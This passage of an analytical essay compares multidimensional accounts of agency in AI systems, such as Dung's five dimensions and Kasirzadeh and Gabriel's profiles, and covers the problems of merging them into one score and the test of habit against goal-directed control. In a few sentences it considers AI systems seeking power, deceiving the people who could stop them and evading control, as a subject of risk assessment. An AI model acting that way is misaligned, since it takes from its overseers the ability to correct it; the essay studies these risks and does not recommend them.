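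Goal-directedness is not fully independent of intentionality, another of Dung's five dimensions. People who act for a reason typically choose an action because they believe it will lead to something they want, which looks like goal-directed control with reflection added. A system high in intentionality would then have to be high in goal-directedness too. This is consistent with Dung's claims, since he asserts independence only for the other four dimensions, but it means some combinations of the five probably don't occur.

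He also assumes that each dimension is unified, which keeps his account of agency from becoming endlessly complicated. This assumption is the most open to doubt, because a dimension that combines several properties is itself a single scale covering a narrower subject. The objections to ranking all agents on one scale therefore apply to it too.

### Whether each dimension is one thing

The lower part of Dung's goal-directedness dimension depends on whether ascribing a goal to a system is useful, while the top requires a mechanism for choosing actions. Ascribing goals to the hunting spider *Portia* and to the purely reactive part of AlphaGo is useful, but there is no clear evidence that either has such a mechanism. A planner that picked a new goal at random every few seconds would be the reverse case. It would calculate the expected value of every action, but it would not keep seeking any one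 state, and no goal would help anyone predict it for long. It would apparently score zero, like the calculator, despite having the mechanism required for the top of the scale.

Dung could reply that the dimension measures how directly the value of outcomes shapes behaviour. Habits reflect what was valuable in the past, while goal-directed control reflects what is valuable now. This ordering is sensible, but a distinction in Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* creates a difficulty for it. A system with "clean" goal-directedness has a goal and a separate engine of knowledge and reasoning that could serve a different goal equally well. "Messy" goal-directedness comes from a tangle of local rules, impulses and desires, in which goals are hard to tell from abilities. Carlsmith, who admits that he isn't fully clear on the distinction, suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. We can work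 out how to do an unfamiliar task, but we also sometimes take a cookie from the jar without having decided to.

One of his examples is a bond trader with good rules of thumb, who will often do better than a trader who reasons about every deal. The same rules would fail in another market, such as cryptocurrency. While both trade bonds, the first trader's deals are easier to predict from the goal of making money, but the second trader shows more goal-directed control. Whether a single value for goal-directedness ranks one trader higher or rates them equal, it hides the difference that will matter if they change markets.

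The example also suggests that training need not raise every sign of agency together. Carlsmith thinks that varied environments favour explicit reasoning, whereas a need for speed in a narrow range of situations favours local rules. Training for speed in a narrow range of situations could therefore make a system more successful in its usual environment but less likely to reason explicitly about how to succeed.

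Messy goal-directedness is also a problem for profiles. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other enjoys the work. The second will probably do the job better, because the first applicant's compassion will interfere with the work. If ability depends on goals in this way, nobody can score how well an agent pursues goals in general without asking which goals.

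Autonomy is harder to defend as a single dimension. Dung's levels rank a scripted video-game character, which acts without a prompt but has learned nothing, above ChatGPT, which learned nearly everything it does from data but waits for a prompt. This is because he counts learning only if a system already acts without a prompt. He takes the learning requirement from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which would suggest the opposite order. It describes an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own learning.

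A system can have either property, self-starting or learning, without the other. A timer that prompts the model every morning makes it start without anyone's involvement, but leaves what it has learned unchanged. Further training changes what it has learned, but it still waits for a prompt. Self-starting is independence from the user and learning is independence from the designer, so the two are distinct even if, as Dung might say, both are forms of independence from other people.

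It is also unclear what should count as learning in a model whose training has ended. For a cat, birth is a natural starting point. For a model, nearly all of its knowledge is learned if we count from the start of training, but built in if we count from its release.

### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw their dimensions from seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They propose four, each with levels from 0 to 5:

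- *Autonomy*, adapted from the engineers' scale for self-driving cars. At 0 the system acts only as the person in charge dictates. At 1 it does one task by itself, and at 2 several, with the person ready to take over. At 3 it does most tasks but needs input for critical decisions. At 4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at 5 it does everything without oversight.
- *Efficacy*, which combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. A system that can only observe is at 0, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment is at 5.
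- *Goal complexity.* A system with no goal is at 0. At 1 it pursues one goal directly, and at 2 it does so through a more complex sequence of actions. At 3 it breaks a goal into subgoals, and at 4 it has to balance and order many of them. At 5 it can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones.
- *Generality.* A system that can't do any task is at 0, and one that has mastered a single task is at 1. Level 2 covers a set of related tasks, such as board games, and level 3 covers several domains that need different abilities. Level 4 covers most human cognitive work, and level 5 all of it.

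They then rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Three of the six pairs have a clear order, because one system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. In the other three, each system scores higher on at least one dimension. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on every other dimension. The Waymo car scores higher than both language models on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, since it only drives.

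The profile view needs pairs of systems that each score higher than the other on some dimension, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's pairs depend on fine judgements. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 for autonomy partly because people have to start its tasks and check its output. People also have to start and end AlphaGo's games, yet AlphaGo gets a 3 because it chooses its moves without oversight. If AlphaGo were one level lower for autonomy, ChatGPT-3.5 would match or exceed it on every dimension.

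Kasirzadeh and Gabriel disagree more with Dung, who gives a text-only language model no efficacy and video-game AI a little, because the game program at least controls a virtual environment. By that reasoning, AlphaGo should score higher than ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it lower, because ChatGPT-3.5 can influence what people think and decide, while AlphaGo can affect only a game. Both accounts call the dimension efficacy, but they differ on whether an effect counts as the system's own if it passes through somebody else's decision.

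The goal complexity dimension seems to mix how hard a goal is to reach with how many parts it has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a maze with many steps and many choices at each turn. Go fits that description well, and they mention that its possible variations outnumber the atoms in the universe. But AlphaGo gets only a 2, because it has a single goal. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3, the level for breaking a goal into subgoals, although they say it lacks the reasoning needed to do this for sufficiently complex requests.

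Profiles also change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that tools can raise a model's efficacy, memory lets it pursue longer-term goals, and better reasoning may raise autonomy and goal complexity at once. Deploying an unchanged model in a service with hundreds of millions of users can also increase its efficacy. Because a profile therefore describes a model together with its tools and setting, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing the profile for each deployment.

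ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude with tools differ in their underlying models as well as their tools, so comparing them can't show which change raised which value. The fact that three of the four values rise together is therefore not good evidence for a single scale. A better test would add tools, memory and reasoning separately to one model.

Dung's remarks about language models describe an earlier generation. He limited them to models that had no additions such as tools and could only return text. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts chatbots, which often do harm when a person acts on their output, with agents that can hack a website themselves. By Dung's own criteria, a language model that can act through software has some efficacy, and one that runs on a schedule arguably has minimal autonomy. The Claude model in the table dates from 2024, so its profile can't be used to judge present-day agents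 either.

### Lists made for other purposes

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate the damage that such systems might do. They don't define agency, but name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- *underspecification*: the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it;
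- *directness of impact*: its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- *goal-directedness*: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective;
- *long-term planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

One example is a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write the text, but with a more agentic system they only have to supply the topic.

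Dung borrowed two of his dimensions, efficacy and planning, from this list. But Chan and colleagues left out autonomy because they think it combines several things that they want to keep apart. They point to factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but, in their view, have no agency, because they stay in the factory and affect only the product. This fits awkwardly with their list, since a robot with no person in the loop should score well on directness of impact, and it plainly serves an objective. But it has no freedom over how to do the job. If that is enough to deny it agency, underspecification matters more than a list of four characteristics suggests.

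One account, from the debate over whether advanced AI would seek power, divides agency into six traits, all matters of degree. *Self-awareness* is understanding that one is part of the world and affects it. *Planning* is considering many possible courses of action, including long ones. *Consequentialism* is choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. *Scale* is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. *Coherence* is being united behind the plan one judges best, which people lose when they feel conflicted. *Flexibility* is adapting the plan as circumstances change.

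All six are features of how a system thinks. The list leaves out efficacy and autonomy, so Dung's patient with locked-in syndrome would rate no lower on any of the six. Those omissions suit the list's purpose, because whether a system would come to want power as a means to something else depends on its reasoning, not on whether it could get power.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), the most recent survey, finds that researchers still have no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. Companies also differ, with OpenAI's definition emphasising accomplishing tasks independently for the user and Anthropic's emphasising a model's control over its own process and its use of tools. The survey uses five dimensions from Bent's earlier paper, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). That paper places a system on each dimension only if it meets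 minimum requirements for being an agent, much as Dung first requires minimal goal-directedness.

The table below matches the five lists. "Part of" means that a list covers the property inside a broader dimension.

| Property | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Six traits | Chan and colleagues | Lassiter and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | goal-directedness | goal complexity | consequentialism | goal-directedness | goal-directed behaviour |
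| Affecting the world | efficacy | efficacy | – | directness of impact | environmental interaction |
| Working without supervision | autonomy | autonomy | – | part of directness of impact | autonomy |
| Planning ahead | planning | part of goal complexity | planning; scale | long-term planning | part of learning and adaptation |
| Learning or adapting | part of autonomy | – | flexibility | – | learning and adaptation |
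| Staying consistent | – | – | coherence | – | temporal coherence |
| Range of tasks | – | generality | – | – | part of learning and adaptation |
| Choosing one's own means | – | – | – | underspecification | – |
| Acting for reasons one can endorse | intentionality | – | – | – | – |
| Knowing one is part of the world | – | – | self-awareness | – | – |

The pursuit of goals is the only thing that every list treats as a separate dimension, but the lists measure different things under that heading. AlphaGo should score very well on Chan and colleagues' goal-directedness because its designers trained it for one quantifiable objective, and it scores badly on goal complexity for the same reason. A person who balances a career, a family and a garden would probably score badly on goal-directedness and well on goal complexity.

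Other accounts use shorter lists. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to have a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that model changes. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses goal complexity, adaptability, autonomy and environmental complexity. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) also finds that existing definitions treat a system as more agentic if it works in a more complex environment. Environmental complexity is a property of the task as much as of the system.

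Different names can also make the lists look less alike than they are. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares the attributes that different authors use and finds temporal coherence only in Bent's work, where it means functioning consistently over time with the help of memory. But coherence, one of the six traits, is similar, and people who keep changing their goals often lack both.

Where the lists agree, they are not independent. Dung and Bent both drew on Chan and colleagues, and *The AI Agent Index* uses the same four characteristics. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* traces several accounts of autonomy to the same passage in Russell and Norvig. A dimension may recur because later authors read earlier ones, so its recurrence is weaker evidence that it matters than if several authors had identified it separately.

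Scales with the same name can also measure different things. Lassiter and Bent collect four rival scales for autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the tasks that a system does without oversight. Another scale grades the system's role, from tool to independent agent, and a third grades the user's role, from operator to observer. The OECD's scale grades whether a person has to approve each action or can only step in to stop it. Proponents of the scale based on the user's role argue that designers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable model that asks permission at every step would score low on their scale.

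The survey also shows how measurement could make separate dimensions look like a single scale. Lassiter and Bent list one efficiency score, which counts text generated and tool calls per completed task, under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. They list a score for choosing the right tool under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. If researchers measured the dimensions this way, the results would tend to rise together, partly because the same score would count towards two dimensions.

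### Is the choice of dimensions arbitrary?

With so many lists, it's natural to object that any particular one is arbitrary. Nothing obvious stops an author from adding self-awareness, dropping autonomy or splitting planning in two. Dung answers that a list should earn its place by its usefulness and its power to explain. He names six virtues that he thinks an account of agency should have:

- *origin-neutrality*: it allows for agents that did not evolve;
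- *multiple realisability*: it allows for agents made of different materials, such as brains or silicon;
- *a distinctive epistemic role*: agency helps to explain things in its own right, and doesn't reduce to intelligence or sentience (bacteria are minimal agents but seem to have neither);
- *faithfulness to established usage*: earlier research already connects each dimension with agency;
- *determinacy*: for most systems there is a fact about whether they are agents, and evidence can bear on it (for example, knowing that AlphaGo simulates possible continuations is enough to know that it has some ability to plan);
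- *informativeness*: the account describes differences that a yes-or-no verdict would miss.

He leaves open whether the account's usefulness is a sign that it captures what agency really is, or whether usefulness is all we should require of it.

These virtues support using a profile more than they support Dung's particular five dimensions. The first two don't favour a profile at all, since MEG also applies to systems of any origin and material. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions seem to have most of the virtues to about the same degree as Dung's five. Informativeness does favour a profile over one number, but taken alone it would also favour fifty dimensions over five. Dung wants to keep the list of dimensions short, but he gives no rule for when to stop splitting agency into more of them.

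Dung's answer is stronger when someone has a definite question, such as whether an AI system might seize power. He argues that a system with no goals would not systematically seek power, and that one without long-term planning could hardly accumulate it. If the system depends on people to start it and to carry out its actions, they can stop helping once they notice a problem, although it might deceive them first. Intentionality could raise or lower the risk, since a system that reflects on its goals may be less predictable or may be less prone to dangerous ambitions.

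Some philosophers think that a being's interests matter if it can reflectively endorse them. On that view, intentionality is the crucial dimension for deciding whether a system matters morally for its own sake. Efficacy looks irrelevant to that question, since people with locked-in syndrome can barely move but matter no less than anyone else. An overall score that counted efficacy would therefore be misleading about moral status, even though it would be useful for assessing power.

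Kasirzadeh and Gabriel defend their choice of dimensions similarly, by connecting each one to a decision about regulation. Autonomy affects how closely people need to monitor a system, and efficacy affects how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want. Generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough, which explains why they include it even though they acknowledge that some definitions they surveyed don't mention it.

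So a list of dimensions can suit one question but be arbitrary for another. Dung, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, argues about what should be useful, but neither paper tests whether people could predict a system's behaviour better from its profile than from an overall score alone.

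## Whether the dimensions can be combined into one number

Having several dimensions does not rule out an overall score. A person's height combines the lengths of their legs, torso and head, and that one figure is enough for a builder deciding how high to make a door. The lengths can simply be added because they share a unit and a centimetre of leg matters as much to the builder as a centimetre of torso. Autonomy, planning and the other dimensions of agency share no obvious unit, so an overall score requires a rule for combining them.

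### Dominance

The safest rule for comparing systems is dominance. On Dung's account, a system has more agency than any system it dominates. A speaker who has a single dimension in mind should name it. When each of two systems is higher than the other on some dimension, Dung doesn't assume there is an answer to which has more agency.

Such a pair is not a tie. If two systems had exactly equal agency, a slight improvement to one would put it ahead. But if one is far better at planning and the other is far more autonomous, making the planner slightly more autonomous still leaves it behind on autonomy, so neither dominates. Similarly, adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg did not settle the choice between it and the wedding album.

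If the dimensions vary independently, dominance rarely decides anything. Take two systems at random and suppose that they never tie. The first has an even chance of being higher on each dimension, so its chance of being higher on all k dimensions is (1/2)^k. The second has the same chance, so

P(one dominates the other) = 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

For two dimensions this is a half, for four it is 1 in 8, and for five it is 1 in 16.

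One system is much more likely to dominate another if the dimensions are correlated. If the five dimensions follow a normal distribution and every pair of dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, one system dominates the other in a third of cases. At a correlation of 0.9, this rises to about 70%, so about 30% of pairs of systems still can't be ranked this way.

Ties also raise the share of pairs that dominance can order. If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions were independent and each of their six levels equally likely, dominance would order about 23% of pairs, compared with 12.5% without ties. It orders three of the six pairs in their table of four systems. That higher share might reflect correlation between the dimensions, but four systems are far too few to tell. Finer scales would also break some ties and leave fewer pairs ordered, so coarse levels can make a group of systems look closer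 to a single scale than it is.

### Why adding the levels fails

A score that ranks every pair of systems has to let a high level on one dimension make up for a low level on another. The simplest way to do this is to add the levels. A system with the profile (5, 1, 1) then scores 7 and ranks above a system with the profile (2, 2, 2), which scores 6.

But these levels are ordinal, which means that they give an order without any distances. Nothing makes the step from level 1 to level 2 the same size as the step from level 4 to level 5. We could therefore replace the labels 1, 2 and 5 with 1, 4 and 6, which keeps them in the same order:

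| Profile | Total with labels 1, 2, 5 | Total with labels 1, 4, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1) | 7 | 8 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 12 |

The second system now wins easily, although neither system has changed.

The ranking of real profiles can also depend on how the levels are scored. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add their four levels together, but the totals would be 14 points for the Waymo car and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the step from level 2 to level 3 of generality were worth three points instead of one, Claude would have 15 and the car would still have 14.

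Textbooks often turn this problem into a rule against averaging ordinal values. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* illustrates the rule with temperature. Researchers whose instrument shows only which of two places is hotter shouldn't average its readings to find out which of two groups of places is hotter. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the types of scale and their rules in 1946, and statisticians have argued about them for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who still rely on his categories ignore both the early criticisms and later developments in data analysis. But the objection to adding levels of agency holds even without a general ban, because two equally defensible sets of labels give opposite answers. Anyone who publishes a total therefore has to defend the spacing it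 assumes between levels.

Some rules give the same ranking after the levels are relabelled. If we rank systems by their lowest level, (2, 2, 2) beats (5, 1, 1) under any labels, provided that we relabel every dimension in the same way. But this rule assumes that level 2 of autonomy and level 2 of planning are equally high, and it's hard to see what would make that true. The rule would also put a person with locked-in syndrome at the bottom solely because their efficacy is low.

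### A score that already merges two scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do combine two ordinal scales within their efficacy dimension. One ranks the size of a system's effects, and the other ranks the kind of environment it affects, including "mediated" environments, which it reaches through people.

| Size of effects | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
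| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the three sizes of effect and the three environments are each numbered from 1 to 3, every entry below the table's first row is the sum of its two numbers minus one. In the table, a step from simulated to mediated environments therefore counts the same as a step from minor to intermediate effects.

Three very different combinations are rated level 3: near-total control of a simulated world, substantial and lasting influence through people, and minor effects on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present it as a strength that the last two share a level, because this shows that a consequential environment can amplify limited abilities. But they think basic controls may be enough for agents confined to a simulation, while they call for comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments for agents that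 reach the physical world. A regulator who knew only that a system was at level 3 couldn't tell which advice applied.

They describe the levels as heuristics and accept that the weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses. They also suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of a system's actions, which would mean combining still more dimensions.

A better measure could give distances between the table's rows, but the columns would still be ranks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention *empowerment*, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. They treat it as a number from 0 to 1 and put the boundaries between minor, intermediate and comprehensive effects at 0.33 and 0.67. To get distances between the columns, someone would still have to decide how much more a given amount of influence matters on a street than in a game.

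### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Philosophers have found the same problem in ordinary words such as "healthy". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on how they compare in heart function, muscle strength, freedom from disease and so on. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) treat each dimension as if it were a voter. This lets them use social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' preferences into a group ranking.

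Its best-known result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Applied to dimensions of agency, it concerns six conditions:

- the dimensions supply only orders, with no distances and no comparisons between one dimension and another;
- the overall ranking covers every pair of systems and is transitive;
- the rule works for every possible combination of levels;
- a system that is higher on every dimension is higher overall;
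- the overall order of two systems depends only on the levels of those two;
- there is no dimension on which being higher always makes a system higher overall.

No rule meets all six conditions when there are several dimensions and at least three systems to rank. Since people compare each other's health without difficulty, D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one of the conditions fails for most words like "healthy", not that overall health is an incoherent idea.

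Dung would have trouble rejecting the third condition, since he holds that four of his five dimensions can vary freely, at least in principle. The condition seems easier to reject for those who think some combinations of levels may never occur, but weaker versions of it also lead to impossibility results.

Giving up the second condition allows other rules, but they don't produce a scale. One is majority rule, which ranks one system above another if it scores higher on more dimensions. Suppose three systems have the profiles A = (3, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 3) and C = (1, 3, 2). A outscores B on the first two dimensions, B outscores C on the first and third, and C outscores A on the second and third. Each system would have more agency than one of the others and less than the other, so none could come first.

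Dominance, another such rule, is transitive but leaves many pairs unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible that most everyday comparisons have such large gaps. For example, we readily call someone with a strong heart and a slightly stiff knee healthier than someone with severe heart disease and perfect knees, although neither dominates the other.

### Better measurements still need weights

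The most promising way to get a single scale is to give up the first condition and measure more than order. If we know the distances on each dimension, and can compare a unit of one with a unit of another, we can use a weighted sum:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Here v is a system's value on a dimension and w is the weight of that dimension. If each dimension has a true zero and no negative values, we can multiply instead:

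score = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × vₖ^wₖ

Suppose that system A plans eight hours ahead and takes 25% of its actions without approval, while system B plans two hours ahead and takes 90% of its actions without approval. If we add the two values, A scores higher, 8.25 to 2.9. If we measure planning in days instead of hours, B scores higher, about 0.98 to 0.58, because the choice of unit determines how much weight planning gets in the sum.

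Multiplying the values avoids this difficulty. A scores higher than B, by 2 to 1.8, when time is measured in hours, and the ratio is the same in days. But the exponents in the formula are also weights, and the measurements don't determine them. Squaring the share of unapproved actions puts B ahead, by 1.62 to 0.5. Multiplication also gives a total of zero to any system that scores zero on one of the dimensions included. A person with locked-in syndrome, whom Dung regards as an agent without efficacy, would score zero, the same as a table.

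D'Ambrosio and Hedden accept that the weights are open, and conclude that such comparisons are vague. They call a comparison determinately true if it holds under every way of combining the dimensions that the context allows. This leaves room for a position between dominance and a single score. Suppose that two systems score (5, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), that the differences between scores are meaningful, and that the weights add up to 1. The first system then ranks higher whenever the first dimension has a weight above 25%. If everyone agrees that this weight should be between 30% and 60%, they can agree on the order without settling the exact weight. This method could order many more pairs than dominance does, but it requires people to agree on roughly how much each dimension matters.

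### Dimensions of different kinds

Combining the dimensions is also difficult because they may need different types of scale. We can measure a system's planning horizon in hours and say that one horizon is twice as long as another. Intentionality may allow only an order, with reflection above mere belief. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that applies to such cases. It assumes that the dimensions fall into at least two groups with no comparisons between them, and that tiny changes do not drastically affect the ranking. Together with conditions much like Arrow's, these assumptions imply that a single group decides the whole ranking, with the other dimensions not even breaking ties.

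Hedden and Nebel think the theorem depends on a confusion about what a change in the numbers means. Suppose the figures for some objects' length, width and height all double. Either the objects really are twice as large in each direction, or somebody has switched from inches to half inches. A change of unit shouldn't affect which object counts as bigger overall. But the theorem also requires overall rankings to stay the same under certain real changes in the things ranked, and for many concepts there is no obvious reason why they should. Once we compare the properties themselves (5 kilograms, for example, rather than just the number 5), the requirement is much less plausible.

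Given this reply, the relabelling example shows only that we can't get an overall order by adding bare labels. It leaves open whether such an order exists, because somebody could compare the descriptions behind the labels directly. They might judge that a system which starts its own tasks but barely plans is less of an agent than one which does both moderately well, and changing the labels would not affect that judgement. But it is hard to find judgements that people share. Dung already disagrees with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel about how to order AlphaGo and a text-only language model on efficacy alone. Hedden and Nebel propose no method of their own for making overall comparisons, and doubt that one method would suit every concept.

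In *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), the philosopher Michael Morreau uses Arrow's theorem to argue that there is no overall similarity, only similarity in particular respects. The same could be true of agency. But his argument depends on the claim that the respects only rank things, and some dimensions of agency, such as how far ahead a system plans, seem to provide more than a ranking.

### The dispute over levels of consciousness

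Researchers on consciousness have had a similar argument. Doctors often speak of levels of consciousness, as if coma, anaesthesia, sleep and waking could be ranked on one scale. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016), in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?*, object that these states differ in several respects and that no single ordering captures them. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) extend the idea to other species in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*. They distinguish the richness of perception, the richness of evaluation, unity at one time, unity across time, and consciousness of self. They conclude that each species has its own profile and that no single scale ranks species as more or less conscious. Dung compares the reasoning behind his account of agency with theirs.

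Health, however, also has many dimensions, and we still compare people's overall health. Having several dimensions therefore does not rule out a single scale without another premise, perhaps that one species often ranks higher than another on some important dimensions and lower on others, and that no way of weighting those dimensions is better than the rest. The argument about agency needs the same premise, and a list of dimensions does not establish it.

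### If the dimensions rise together

The best defense of a single number is statistical. If planning, autonomy and the other dimensions correlate strongly across real systems, the choice of weights would matter much less, because almost any sensible weighting would produce nearly the same ranking. Psychologists defend a general factor of intelligence in a similar way. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so one score predicts a good deal about all of them.

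The strength of the correlation decides how much a single score can preserve. If we put k dimensions on a common statistical scale and every pair has a correlation of r, their average accounts for this share of the variation between systems:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For five dimensions, the share is 20% when r is 0, 60% when r is 0.5 and 92% when r is 0.9. At 0.9, dominance still leaves about three pairs in ten unordered, but most of those pairs are nearly equal, so their order matters little. A strong enough correlation would therefore make a single scale adequate for most practical purposes, even if agency has several dimensions in principle.

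The closest evidence comes from tests of what AI systems can do. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The scores correlated positively and supported a general factor, along with a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. But Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the results better than one.

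Even a perfect general factor in these scores would not measure agency, because the tests record how well a model answers questions, not whether it starts work without a prompt, acts without approval or keeps to a goal when something disturbs it. Giving a model a schedule and control of a web browser can increase its autonomy and efficacy without changing the model. A company might also give its most capable model the least freedom, and capability and autonomy would then move in opposite directions.

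Any correlation between the dimensions also depends on which systems we include. In a group consisting of a thermostat, a fish and a person, nearly all the dimensions rise together. Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, a system with higher efficacy never has less complex goals than another, but in three of the four pairs that differ in both autonomy and generality, the more autonomous system is less general. Even a strong correlation among existing systems may not last, because it partly reflects what people have chosen to build. If a designer added long-term planning and nothing else, the new system would break the pattern, and a score based on that pattern would overrate or underrate it on the other dimensions.

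### Weights set by a purpose

The builder needed only one figure for a person's height because the door settled what mattered. A definite question about agency can do the same. In Dung's discussion of power-seeking and moral status, the dimensions play different parts:

| Dimension | Risk of seeking power | Moral status based on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | necessary | necessary but not sufficient |
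| Autonomy | raises the risk | no stated role |
| Efficacy | raises the risk | no stated role |
| Planning | probably necessary for taking power | may give a system an interest in not being killed |
| Intentionality | could raise or lower the risk | may make a system's interests count |

Dung is tentative about both columns. He notes that the dominant view bases moral status on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and he doesn't commit to the claim that agency is enough. Planning matters to moral status because death frustrates long-term goals, but having such goals doesn't by itself make a system's interests count.

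Some of the entries are also requirements, which a weighted sum handles badly because it would let high efficacy make up for missing goals. A score for this risk should combine the other dimensions only if the system has goals. Autonomy and efficacy shouldn't be treated as requirements, because a low value on either lowers the risk without removing it. Dung points out that people could still use such a system to harm others, and that it could find ways to become more autonomous and efficacious.

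No single set of weights would work for assessing both the risk of seeking power and moral status. A trading program that runs unattended and plans months ahead, but cannot reflect on its goals, should rank higher than a person with locked-in syndrome for the risk of seeking power. The person should rank far higher for moral status.

The weights for power-seeking and the weights for moral status would also need different kinds of support. Researchers could choose the first set by finding which weights best predict which systems evade control or acquire resources they were not given. The second set would have to come from an ethical argument, because no record of behaviour could settle how much reflection should count towards moral status.

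## Goal-directed control, habit and compulsion

Experiments on habit can test whether different signs of goal-directedness rise together. With enough repetition, an animal may grow more persistent in an action but less sensitive to its outcome.

Two rats may press a lever equally often, one because it wants the food (goal-directed control) and the other out of habit. As long as the food stays good, nobody could tell which is which by watching them.

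### Spoiling the reward

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell them apart, by changing the value of the food. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the test (called *outcome devaluation*) usually goes like this:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, away from the lever. The rat either eats its fill of them in its home cage or eats some and then receives lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
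3. The rat returns to the lever and the experimenter counts its presses. No pellets arrive during this stage.

The pellets must be withheld at the end because otherwise the rat could learn at the lever that pressing now produces something unpleasant, and even a rat acting purely from habit would slow down. Without them, the rat can only respond to the change by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having.

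After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food.

Goal-directed control therefore requires an animal to know the link between action and outcome and to be able to judge the outcome by its present needs. A rat needs both to pass the devaluation test, so failing the test doesn't show which one is missing. Psychologists can test knowledge of the link separately with *contingency degradation*, in which pellets start to arrive whether or not the rat presses. The pellets are as attractive as before, but pressing no longer affects whether they arrive, so a goal-directed rat should press less.

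### Two ways to value an action

Reinforcement learning provides a mathematical version of the distinction. *Model-based* control calculates the value of an action from what the action leads to:

Q_MB(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a produces outcome o, V(o) is the present value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. *Model-free* control stores a single number for each action and adjusts it after every attempt:

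Q_MF(a) ← Q_MF(a) + α · (r − Q_MF(a))

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far each new experience moves the stored number. That number reflects how much reward the action has brought, but not what the reward was.

Suppose every press has produced a pellet worth 1, so the model-based value and the stored value are both 1. The experimenter then spoils the pellets. The model-based value becomes 1 × 0 = 0 before the rat touches the lever again, while the stored value is still 1 because the rat has not pressed the lever since. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press multiplies the stored value by 0.9, so it takes 22 presses to fall below 0.1.

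The stored value would fall just as slowly in a rat whose pellets were still good, since neither rat receives any pellets during the test. Experimenters therefore have to compare pressing for devalued food with pressing for valued food, rather than look only for a decline. The first press after the change would reflect the old value even if learning were fast, so slowness is not the essential difference. With a learning rate of 0.5, for example, the stored value would fall below 0.1 in only four presses, but the first would still reflect the old value.

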